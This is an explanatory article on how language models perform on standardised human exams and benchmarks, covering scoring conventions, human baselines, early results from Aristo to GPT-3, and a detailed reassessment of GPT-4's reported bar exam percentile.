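# Language models and human expert scores on standardised reasoning tests: the climb, what the scores mean, and what they predict

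## What does it mean to say that a model scores at human expert level on a test?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing. Since the early 2020s, developers and outside researchers have given them the exams that people take to enter university, practise law or qualify as doctors. Within a few years, the best models went from failing many of these exams to matching or beating strong candidates on most of them. Developers and researchers have also written harder tests especially for machines.

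Reports of these results often use the phrases "human level" and "expert level", but neither has a fixed meaning. A model can match one group of people on a test and score well below another group who took the same test. Interpreting these phrases requires some knowledge of how a language model takes an exam and how exam scores work for people.

### How a model sits an exam

Researchers call the fragments tokens; a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. To ask a model an exam question, a tester puts the question into the prompt, the text that the model starts from. The model continues the prompt with more text, which a person or a script then turns into a mark.

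OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this procedure in unusual detail. GPT-4 is an old model now, but its exam runs are a good guide to what can vary. For multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's prompt put solved questions from a similar exam before the real question, each with a written explanation and the correct letter. GPT-4 then wrote its own explanation for the new question, and the testers extracted a letter from it. Intermediate reasoning text like this is called a chain of thought. GPT-4 wrote one because the examples in the prompt contained explanations, whereas developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, mainly by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well).

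OpenAI hired one or two contractors with experience of marking each kind of essay, and marked the more technical written answers against the official rubrics. It embedded pictures in the prompt for multiple-choice sections and transcribed diagrams into words for free-response sections. A version of GPT-4 without vision got a meaningless filename in place of each multiple-choice picture.

Chance also affects a model's score. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually draws one at random, so it can answer the same question differently on two runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. OpenAI used a temperature of 0.3 for multiple-choice explanations and 0.6 for free responses. It ran each free-response question only once because human grading was slow.

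Testers have a lot of freedom in how they run a model on a test. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) tested two OpenAI models on university course questions using eight prompting methods, including no worked example, one worked example, and chain of thought with and without examples. A tester can also generate several answers and score the most common one, or count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. OpenAI gave GPT-4 ten attempts per problem on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and its rating was still below the 5th percentile. Some testers connect the model to tools such as a calculator or a search engine. A score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, which is all the software around the model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory and retries.

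### Scores, percentiles and pass marks

A standardised test is given and scored under fixed rules so that different takers' scores can be compared. Most of the vocabulary comes from testing organisations such as the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, a US exam for entry to graduate school, and publishes a *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms*. A raw score is typically the number or percentage of correct answers. Because one edition of an exam can be harder than another, the organisers adjust for difficulty, which is called equating, and convert the result to a common scale to get the scaled score. LSAC, the council that runs the LSAT for US law-school admission, deducts nothing for wrong answers and converts the raw score to a scale from 120 to 180.

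For the GRE, OpenAI used a simple conversion,

scaled score = 130 + 40 × (share of questions correct).

GPT-4 got 163 on the quantitative section with images and 157 without. Working backwards, that is 82.5% correct against 67.5%. In percentiles the drop was from about the 80th to about the 62nd, which is a lot of human candidates to fall behind for want of some pictures. (The two runs also differed slightly in how the testers obtained the letter, a mismatch that OpenAI believed had minimal effect.)

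A percentile is the share of a comparison group, called the norm group, that scored lower. The same score can therefore have different percentiles in different norm groups. College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles* gives two percentiles for every score on the SAT, the US university admission test. A total score of 1200 is at the 81st percentile of all US students in the last two years of school, weighted to include those who never take the SAT, and at the 75th percentile of recent graduates who took it.

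Percentiles also depend on how ties are counted. LSAC counts only the takers who scored lower, College Board counts those who scored equal or lower, and ETS says the usual method is to count the lower scorers plus half of those who tied. The choice hardly matters on a fine scale, but it does on the Advanced Placement exams, which US school pupils take for university credit and which are scored from 1 to 5. In biology, 15% of candidates got a 5. GPT-4 did too, so its percentile was anywhere from 85 to 100 depending on the convention. Percentiles are also unevenly spaced, so the gap between the 90th and 95th nearly always represents a larger difference in performance than the gap between the 45th and 55th.

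Some exams have a cut score, the minimum needed to pass. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors take in three Steps, sets its passing standard by level of proficiency, with no quota of passes or failures. According to USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring*, candidates typically need to answer about 60% of the multiple-choice items correctly. Since January 2022, USMLE has reported Step 1 results to candidates only as pass or fail.

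A test is reliable if the same taker, with no change in knowledge, would get much the same score on another occasion. The standard error of measurement estimates how much that score would vary, in points. LawHub's *How Is the LSAT Scored?* explains that law schools receive each LSAT score with a band around it for this reason. The standard error on the LSAT has tended to be about 2.6 points. GPT-4 scored 163 on the LSAT with images and 161 without. That gap is smaller than the standard error, so between two people it would be weak evidence of a difference in ability. A model's scores may vary more or less than a person's, and one run is not enough to tell which.

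Validity is how well scores suit the purpose they are used for, so a test can be valid for one purpose and poor for another. A separate literature covers construct validity in models, which is whether a score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), part of that literature, reviews 445 benchmark papers.

How to read a score depends on the test's purpose. The SAT, GRE and LSAT are aptitude tests for admission that mostly serve to rank applicants, so a percentile is the natural way to read them. Licensing exams such as the US bar exam and the medical Steps decide who may practise, so their scores are read against a cut score, the minimum needed to pass. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. It often has no official human score scale, only a percentage correct, and any human figure next to it comes from people the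 researchers recruited themselves.

### Four claims under one phrase

"Human level" can mean that the model reaches the test's passing score, which is a weaker claim than it sounds. According to USMLE figures, 91% of the 25,126 examinees from US MD-granting schools passed Step 1 in 2025, so a model that only just passed would be near the bottom tenth of that group.

Scoring at human expert level can mean that the model beats the median candidate. Percentile claims are of this kind, including OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, which other researchers later disputed. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) reports a more modest result. GPT-4 earned 24 of 40 points on a university exam, level with the average student, though the graders knew which script was GPT-4's.

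Scoring at human expert level can mean that the model does as well as experts recruited to answer the same questions, or that it beats the best individual, as when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

These standards can easily differ. Suppose a licensing exam for bridge inspectors has 100 questions and a pass mark of 60. Last year 1,000 people sat it; the median score was 74 and the best was 97. Researchers pay ten working inspectors to sit the same paper. The inspectors average 83, and a model gets 78.

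| Claim | Figure to compare | Model at 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the cut score | 60 | True |
| Beats the median candidate | 74 | True |
| Equals the recruited experts | 83 | False |
| Beats the best individual | 97 | False |

Even if the model's score stays the same, changing the people it is compared with can change which claims are true. If the norm group includes only first-time candidates, and their median is 80, the second claim fails. If the ten inspectors are unpaid and in a hurry, and average 71, the third claim is true. With both changes, the model matches the experts but scores below the typical first-time candidate. This is odd but possible, because first-time candidates have just spent months on practice papers and inspectors with twenty years' experience have not. The four claims therefore have no fixed order of difficulty. Even "the best individual" depends on the group, since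 the best of ten inspectors may score well below the best of 1,000 candidates.

All four claims are about how high a model scores. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from being human-like, which would also require similar errors and uncertainty. A model could reach human level on a mathematics test by methods quite unlike a person's.

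### Where the human number comes from

The exam organisers supply the human figures for the first two claims. For the third, researchers have to produce a human baseline, meaning the measured or estimated score of people on the questions given to the model. According to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), researchers at the time usually averaged the scores of a few judges, took their majority vote, or measured how often annotators agreed. Some papers added an "expert" ceiling, typically by testing researchers who had helped to create the dataset.

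These choices are not interchangeable. Suppose that five people each answer 80% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right with probability

0.8⁵ + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 10(0.8³)(0.2²) ≈ 0.94.

A committee at 94% is a very different opponent from a person at 80%, and a results table may label either one "human".

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough analysis of such baselines cited here. It examines how the human scores were obtained for SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language-understanding tasks. The best systems of the early 2020s outscored the human baseline on six of them. On almost every task, people had answered only a sample of the questions that the systems answered. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sample was 100 questions, about 3% of the test. The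 human score was 89.0%, and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. But a score of 89% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of questions alone, which is roughly as large as the system's 3.4-point lead.

Scoring rules also varied between tasks, with a majority vote on most and an average on one. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and was not reported for one task. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains some of the low human scores. This is plausible, but they did not re-run the tasks with better-paid people to test it.

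Other baselines are harder to criticise because little about them is on record. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, found well-known comparisons that omitted how many people took part, how they were recruited, or how much their scores varied. One claim that a program beat humans at classifying images rested on a single human annotator. They advise researchers to match the trials given to people and machines, allow for differences such as human fatigue and memory, and follow the ordinary practice of psychology experiments. They also say that participants should not belong to the research team, which rules out the old "expert" ceiling.

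Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three developers' reports on chemical and biological knowledge tests. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They point out that on one of the tests, which covered virology troubleshooting, the experts had to pick every correct option, while the model had to pick just one. The easier format can also hide differences between models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on it, but 35% and 44% respectively on the harder one.

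Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard behind that check, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's.

Some recent benchmarks report who took the test and under what conditions. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks for predictions of the outcomes of scientific experiments, tested experts who had not helped build it, 74.4% of them with doctorates, and gave each one questions in their own field. They answered each question twice, the second time with background notes, because the models did the same. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers, so a claim that a model "beats humans" on it could refer to any of the three groups. Participants could use calculators and translation software but not search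 engines or chatbots.

Careful recruitment does not help if the answer key is wrong or if there is no right answer. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine existing benchmarks, mostly on social and moral judgement, and found that they agreed with the official key 69.7% of the time on average. On one task, telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A model that had learned the key's quirks would look superhuman on that task. This is much less of a worry in subjects like mathematics, where the key can be checked.

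*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing research experiments, has the strictest of the recent baselines. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the "expert baseline" is the best attempt. This moves the baseline from the third claim towards the fourth, because if experts' results follow a bell curve, the better of two will on average score a little over half a standard deviation above the typical expert. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but they had the same time and computing budget as the models, and an AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code for both.

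## What could models do on human exams before GPT-4?

Before general-purpose language models, a program that sat an exam had usually been built for that exam. In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics began the Todai Robot project, which aimed to pass the entrance exam of the University of Tokyo (Todai for short). Its researchers wrote separate systems for mathematics, physics, English and history. The project ended in 2016. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) attributes this partly to the difficulty of building a machine that could "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". In some cases people had also done part of the reading for the systems by modifying or annotating the questions beforehand.

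Clark and colleagues also worked on Aristo, a project the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle started in 2014 to answer school science questions. The first version got well under half of the fourth-grade questions right. In 2016 the best system anywhere scored 59.3% on an eighth-grade exam, which pupils take at 13 or 14. In 2019 Aristo scored 91.6% on eighth-grade questions from the New York Regents science exams, with their original wording. It also scored 93.3% on exams from 2017 to 2019 that its developers had not used.

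That 91.6% covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade paper. The claim that Aristo "passed an eighth-grade science exam" refers only to those questions. Nearly half of the paper asks for written answers about a diagram, and Aristo attempted none of those.

Aristo combined eight solvers. Some searched a large body of text for sentences that matched a question and one of its answers. The solvers that contributed most used early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which the team had trained further on reading-comprehension and science questions. Clark and colleagues examined 30 wrong answers and found that in 57% of them Aristo had retrieved nothing that supported the right one. For example, one question was how an eagle differs from a pelican, and the collection had no sentence comparing the two birds. On another question, about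 roughly how long the Moon takes to go round the Earth, Aristo retrieved the figure of 27.3 days but chose 365 days over 30. It scored 6%, well below guessing, on a simple counting test with questions such as how many objects Daniel is holding after he picks up and drops a few.

### One model, many subjects

OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was not built for any exam. Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples in the prompt, as in GPT-4's exam runs, without training the model further. A one-shot prompt has one example and a zero-shot prompt has none.

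OpenAI tested GPT-3 on 374 analogy questions of the type used in the SAT before 2005. Each required choosing the pair of words related in the same way as a given pair, such as "audacious" and "boldness". GPT-3 scored 65.2% with a few examples in the prompt, 59.1% with one and 53.7% with none. Guessing would give 20%. College applicants had averaged 57%, so GPT-3 beat the average applicant only when the prompt included examples.

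*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test, usually called MMLU, that covers much more than one section of one old exam. Students collected its 15,908 four-option questions from free sources online, including practice questions for the GRE and the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions in each.

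GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects were in science or maths and relied heavily on calculation. GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

MMLU was published with two human baselines. People without special training, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk (a marketplace for small paid online tasks), scored 34.5%, which GPT-3 had already beaten in 2020. The "expert" level of 89.8% is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues took the accuracy of the 95th-percentile candidate on the exams behind the questions where they could find it (about 87% for the medical exam), made what they call an educated guess where they could not, and averaged the results. This makes the baseline less certain than a measured score. It is also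 harder to beat than "expert" suggests, because it combines top-5% performance in each of 57 subjects, including medicine, law and physics, and no single person is that good in all of them.

### Competition mathematics

Since calculation was the weak spot, the next test from much the same group measured it directly. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from US school mathematics competitions. A model has to produce the final answer without being given options, and a script checks it against the key. The best first score was 6.9%, from GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, after extra training on mathematics exercises. GPT-3 itself got 5.2% with a few examples in the prompt.

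For the human comparison, six university students had an hour to solve 20 problems, doing all calculations by hand. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, one who was ambivalent got 13, and two who liked it got 14 and 15. A former national olympiad contestant and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 each. Hendrycks and colleagues call this comparison "rough but informative", which seems fair. With 20 problems, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 11 points from the choice of problems alone, so the students' ranking is more reliable than any single score.

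In June 2022 Google researchers reached 50.3% with a model called Minerva, a jump that professional forecasters had not expected. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The researchers took PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, and trained it further on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics. Their prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, so Minerva wrote out its steps too. They had it attempt each problem 64 times and took the most common final answer.

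Minerva scored only 33.6% with one attempt per problem, so the vote made a large difference. Voting helps even a model that is usually wrong, because the wrong answers are scattered and the right one can win with a third of the votes or less. But the students had one attempt each, and with one attempt Minerva scored below the student who disliked mathematics. It beat that student only by voting over 64 attempts. The marking also covered only final answers, so a correct answer reached by faulty steps counted in full.

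### The first licensing exams

Lawyers and doctors tried the next OpenAI models on their own exams within weeks of release. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) tested a version of GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam, which typically counts for half of the total, using an official practice paper they bought from the exam's organisers. GPT-3.5 got 50.3%, compared with an average of 68% for human candidates and 25% for guessing. A raw score of about 60% would be roughly a pass in many states.

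GPT-3.5's scores varied widely between subjects. It nearly matched human candidates on the law of evidence, scoring 63% to their 65%, but in criminal law it scored 35% to their 71%. To find out whether it didn't know the law or was misled by deliberately confusing questions, Bommarito and Katz looked at its second choices, which would earn a candidate no marks. One of its top two answers was right 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which suggests it had some knowledge of the law.

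They tried seven styles of prompt, and the 50.3% comes from the best one, which asked the model to rank its top three answers. Choosing the prompt by its score on the same questions inflates the result slightly. Even so, they expected a model to pass this part of the exam within 18 months.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, went on to the medical exam. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, took the official sample questions of June 2022, removed those with images and put the rest to ChatGPT in three formats. Physicians then judged each response accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate, the last for answers that did not commit to anything. Kung and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold" of about 60% on all three Steps. Much depends on what happens to the indeterminate answers. For the questions in their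 original multiple-choice form, the scores were:

| Exam | Indeterminate answers left out | All answers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 55.8% | 36.1% |
| Step 2 CK | 59.1% | 56.9% |
| Step 3 | 61.3% | 55.7% |

An exam would not exclude a human candidate's vague answers from the score. When indeterminate answers count as wrong, ChatGPT scored below 60% on every Step in this format, and far below on Step 1. Across all three formats, only one of the nine scores reaches 60% (Step 3 with the answer options removed). The right-hand column is a little harsh because an unsure candidate can still guess, but guessing with a one-in-five chance of being right on each indeterminate answer would raise the Step 1 score only to about 43%. It is defensible to describe the Step 2 and 3 scores as "near the pass mark", but that description is generous for Step 1.

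The choice of questions can change the score a lot. In another study, *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, ChatGPT got 64.4% on a free official set for Step 1 and 44% on Step 1 questions from a commercial question bank.

Still, ChatGPT had no special training in medicine. Kung and colleagues point out that it did better than PubMedGPT, a model trained only on biomedical literature, which had scored 50.3%. The comparison is loose because the two models answered different question sets. Even so, a general chatbot could now plausibly compete with a specialist system, which shows how far the field had moved from the Todai approach.

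### Reasoning without the textbook

Licensing exams reward knowledge, and language models learn a lot of it from internet text. Webb, Holyoak and Lu, three psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted problems that could not be solved by recalling that text. For *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), they wrote a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns. Raven's test shows a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last one missing. The new version uses digits instead, which might go up by two along each row, and the test-taker works out the missing cell. Because the problems were new, the answers could not have been in any training data.

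The model was a late variant of GPT-3, the same one that Bommarito and Katz used. Forty undergraduates did the same problems. Ober reports in the university's own account, *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, that GPT-3 solved 80% and the students averaged just under 60%. Problems that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3. Some students beat it, and one got everything right.

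Other groups of 54 to 57 people took three further kinds of analogy test. GPT-3 did better than them on strings of letters, and as well or better on pairs of words. It did clearly worse at picking which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third, where 15 of the 54 students made no mistakes at all. It also failed at a problem from a study of children, which was to move gumballs between bowls with a cardboard tube and other household objects. Its plans were elaborate and mechanically nonsensical. (The children had real objects in front of them, which must have helped.)

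Webb and colleagues at UCLA concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems. Critics rejected this conclusion in *Response* (2023), and the UCLA group defended it with results on altered problems in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024).

### What moved the scores

Several of these papers changed one thing at a time, which allows a rough account of where the gains came from.

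| Change | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, not 13 billion | MMLU | 26.0% | 43.9% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| A few examples in GPT-3's prompt, not none | MMLU | 37.7% | 43.9% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| A few examples in GPT-3's prompt, not none | SAT analogies | 53.7% | 65.2% | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| Further training of PaLM on technical text | MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
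| A vote over 64 attempts, not one attempt | MATH | 33.6% | 50.3% | Lewkowycz and colleagues |

Both scale (larger models trained with more computing power) and training data raised scores in this period, though popular accounts give scale most of the credit. Scale mattered a lot on MMLU, where all three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at the level of guessing. But UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters and extra training on other question sets, scored 48.9%, beating the largest GPT-3. On MATH, scale alone did little, and training data mattered more. PaLM went from 1.5% to 8.8% as it grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, while the smallest Minerva, with about 8 billion, got 14.1% with a single attempt.

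Few-shot prompting raised scores by 6 points on MMLU and by more than 11 on the analogies. Part of this gain probably came from the examples showing the model which answer format to use.

The effect of prompted chain of thought is harder to isolate. Writing out steps lets a model use intermediate results instead of producing the answer in one go. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models scored lower on MATH when they wrote out a solution first, presumably because the steps were so often wrong. A year later, every MATH score that Lewkowycz and colleagues reported for Minerva relied on written steps, so the scores don't show how much came from the steps and how much from the training.

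Asking for explanations gave mixed results on the licensing exams. Bommarito and Katz found that it made little difference. When Kung and colleagues told ChatGPT to justify its view of every option, its score, excluding indeterminate answers, rose by about 9 points on Step 1 and 4 on Step 3, but fell by about 7 on Step 2.

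## Did GPT-4 really score in the top tenth on the bar exam?

Bommarito and Katz had expected a model to pass the multiple-choice part of the bar exam within 18 months, but it took only a few months. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed the whole exam, including the essays, with "a score around the top 10% of test takers". The top-10% ranking has not held up under scrutiny, although the pass has. The ranking most likely came from comparing GPT-4 with an unusually weak group of candidates.

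### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's study covered more than 30 exams, exam sections and programming contests. It used the most recent official past papers OpenAI could find, or practice papers from study guides it bought. For most multiple-choice sections, OpenAI had two papers of the same kind. It adjusted its prompts and method on one, then ran GPT-4 once on the other and reported that score. This avoided the prompt selection that had slightly inflated GPT-3.5's bar result. OpenAI had no spare paper for the US biology olympiad or for a set of self-assessment questions for doctors, so it reused the method it had settled on for AP Biology.

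The prompt for the formal essays included one high-scoring sample essay from the GRE to discourage short answers. OpenAI says it did no training specifically for these exams.

To turn raw marks into official scores, OpenAI used a chart from a test-preparation website for the SAT and calculators from a study site for the AP exams. It took percentiles from the latest score distributions available, and where a score covered a range of percentiles, it plotted the lower end. OpenAI called this last choice conservative, which is true for the AP exams.

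The table shows some of the results, with OpenAI's percentile estimates in brackets. The AMC 10 and AMC 12 are US school mathematics competitions, and LeetCode is a collection of programming exercises.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 (~10th) | 298 (~90th) |
| LSAT (120 to 180) | 149 (~40th) | 163 (~88th) |
| SAT Math (out of 800) | 590 (~70th) | 700 (~89th) |
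| GRE Quantitative (130 to 170) | 147 (~25th) | 163 (~80th) |
| GRE Verbal (130 to 170) | 154 (~63rd) | 169 (~99th) |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 (~54th) | 4 (~54th) |
| Biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 (31st–33rd) | 87 (99th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 (out of 150) | 36 (10th–19th) | 30 (6th–12th) |
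| AMC 12 (out of 150) | 30 (4th–8th) | 60 (45th–66th) |
| LeetCode, hard problems | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

GPT-4 scored much higher than GPT-3.5 on most of the tests, but it did no better on GRE Writing or AP English Literature, and its score on the AMC 10 fell. It got 5 of the 25 AMC 10 questions right, the average result of guessing among five options. It did better on the AMC 12, which is for older pupils, getting 10 of 25 right. With so few questions, the gap could easily be luck, and OpenAI warned that its percentiles for both competitions were rough.

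OpenAI also checked which stage of training GPT-4's exam skill came from. The base model had only learned to predict text. OpenAI then trained it further using people's judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice sections before this further training and 74.0% after it. OpenAI concluded that the skill came mainly from learning to predict text.

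That conclusion is reasonable for the average, but scores on individual exams moved in both directions. The post-trained model scored 13 points higher on AP Chemistry and 13 points lower on AP Microeconomics. The microeconomics section had only 30 questions, so 13 points is four questions. OpenAI did not compare the two models on written answers, where following instructions is an obvious advantage.

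GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 was larger on the bar exam than on any other exam in this table, at 80 percentile points compared with 48 on the LSAT. Yet half of the bar exam's marks are for writing, and GPT-4 had not improved on GRE Writing or on either of the AP English exams. That was a good reason to look at the bar result more closely, though it doesn't prove anything, since marks for legal essays presumably depend more on knowledge of the law than on style.

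### How GPT-4 sat the bar exam

OpenAI left the bar exam testing to outside collaborators. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes their work. Katz and Bommarito's two co-authors worked for Casetext, a legal technology company.

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use, takes 12 hours over two days. It has 200 multiple-choice questions worth 200 points, six essays worth 120, and two "performance tests" worth 80. In a performance test, candidates receive a file of documents and a small library of legal sources and write, for example, a memo. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273 out of 400. The most common is 270, and New York's is 266.

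For the multiple-choice part, the researchers used an official full-length practice paper. OpenAI found none of the bar questions in GPT-4's training data. The researchers ran GPT-4 three times with each combination of prompt and settings and averaged the scores. GPT-4 got 75.7% right, compared with about 68% for human candidates. It beat the human average in five of the seven subjects, scoring 88% in contracts. It fell below the human average in constitutional law and in torts, the law of civil wrongs, where it got 65% and humans got 71%.

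The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. The researchers gave GPT-4 each sub-question separately because it wrote more detailed answers that way, whereas human candidates have to manage the whole question at once. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a lawyer licensed in several states, marked the answers together by comparing them with sample answers that state bars publish. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tests. Its mistakes included miscalculating who should receive the assets of an invalid trust and mishandling the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property law rule that is also notorious among law students.

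The total was 157 + 84 + 56 = 297. OpenAI reported 298, with one more point for the multiple-choice part.

The points for writing are less solid than they look. They match a straight proportion of the marks:

4.2/6 × 120 = 84 and 4.2/6 × 80 = 56.

Real examiners rescale the written marks so that their average and spread roughly match those of the multiple-choice scores. An average of 4.2 could therefore convert to a score above or below 140, depending on how well everyone else wrote.

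### The February candidates

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the 90th-percentile figure came from. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles for it. OpenAI's report cites official score distributions for other exams but lists no source that covers the bar exam.

The best lead on the source of OpenAI's percentiles was a footnote in an early draft of the paper by Katz and colleagues. It mentions a percentile chart from a recent sitting, on which ChatGPT would be below the 10th percentile and GPT-4 "approaching the 90th". OpenAI's figures of "~10th" and "~90th" look like roundings of those phrases. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* kept the qualification, but by April 2023 Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* put GPT-4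 simply "in the 90th percentile".

The best-known charts online are from Illinois, which published percentiles for its own, similar bar exam until it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. The footnote doesn't name its chart, but this one fits GPT-4's score closely.

States hold the exam in July and February, and most February takers have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 people were repeat takers and 284 were first-timers. Repeat takers do much worse, so February results are lower. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July, and in 2023 the state's pass rate was 43% in February and 68% in July. Because more than half of the February group fails, scoring in its top tenth is a much weaker result than the headline suggested.

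On the latest July chart from Illinois, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile. Even that overstates its standing among first-time takers a little, because about 23% of July candidates nationally are repeat takers, who score 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice half.

### The calculation for first-time takers

No one publishes a score distribution for first-time takers, so Martínez estimated one. He assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so he needed only their mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread).

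First-time test-takers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, according to the bar examiners. The examiners scale the written half to match, so he doubled that figure to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam.

For the standard deviation he used a pass rate. If you know the pass mark and the share of candidates below it, you know one point on the curve, and together with the mean that fixes the spread. The formula is

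σ = (x − μ) / z,

where σ is the standard deviation, x the pass mark, μ the mean, and z the number of standard deviations from the mean at which the observed share of candidates fails. Martínez took the pass mark and the first-timers' pass rate from New York, which has the most candidates.

He doesn't print the pass rate, but we can estimate it from his finding that GPT-4 scored at the 62nd percentile of first-timers. On a bell curve, that is about 0.305 standard deviations above the mean. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, so the standard deviation is 10.4 / 0.305 ≈ 34 points. New York's pass mark of 266 is then 0.64 standard deviations below the mean, so about 26% of first-timers fail.

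With a mean of 287.6 and a standard deviation of 34, the rest of the calculation takes a few lines:

- Score of 298: (298 − 287.6) / 34 ≈ 0.31, so about 62% of first-timers score lower.
- Score of 270: (270 − 287.6) / 34 ≈ −0.52, so about 30% of first-timers score lower.
- Without everyone below 270: (0.62 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.46.

The last line compares GPT-4 only with people who passed at the most common pass mark. It agrees, within rounding, with the 45th percentile in Martínez's results, but his abstract and discussion give about the 48th. He doesn't explain the difference, but one of his tables gives the 48th percentile for a score of 300, so he may have rounded GPT-4's score up. Either way, GPT-4 is slightly below the median of this group.

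His method is weak in that it combines a national mean with New York's pass rate, and New York's first-timers may not be typical. Katz and colleagues say that roughly one in five candidates fails at the first attempt. If one in five first-timers scored below 266, the standard deviation would be about 26, and GPT-4 would be at about the 66th percentile of first-timers and the 55th of those who passed. The first-timer figure therefore holds up well. The figure for those who passed is less certain, and the evidence only places GPT-4 at about the middle of that group.

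Martínez repeated the exercise for each half of the exam:

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July takers, Illinois | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time takers | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| Those who passed | ~45th or ~48th | ~69th | ~15th |

GPT-4's overall rank averages a strong multiple-choice half and a mediocre written one, which fits the rest of OpenAI's table much better than the 90th percentile did. The 15th percentile for writing is the roughest estimate here. To get it, Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, as if they had all failed the exam, but a good multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. He acknowledges this and expects the errors on the two halves to cancel out.

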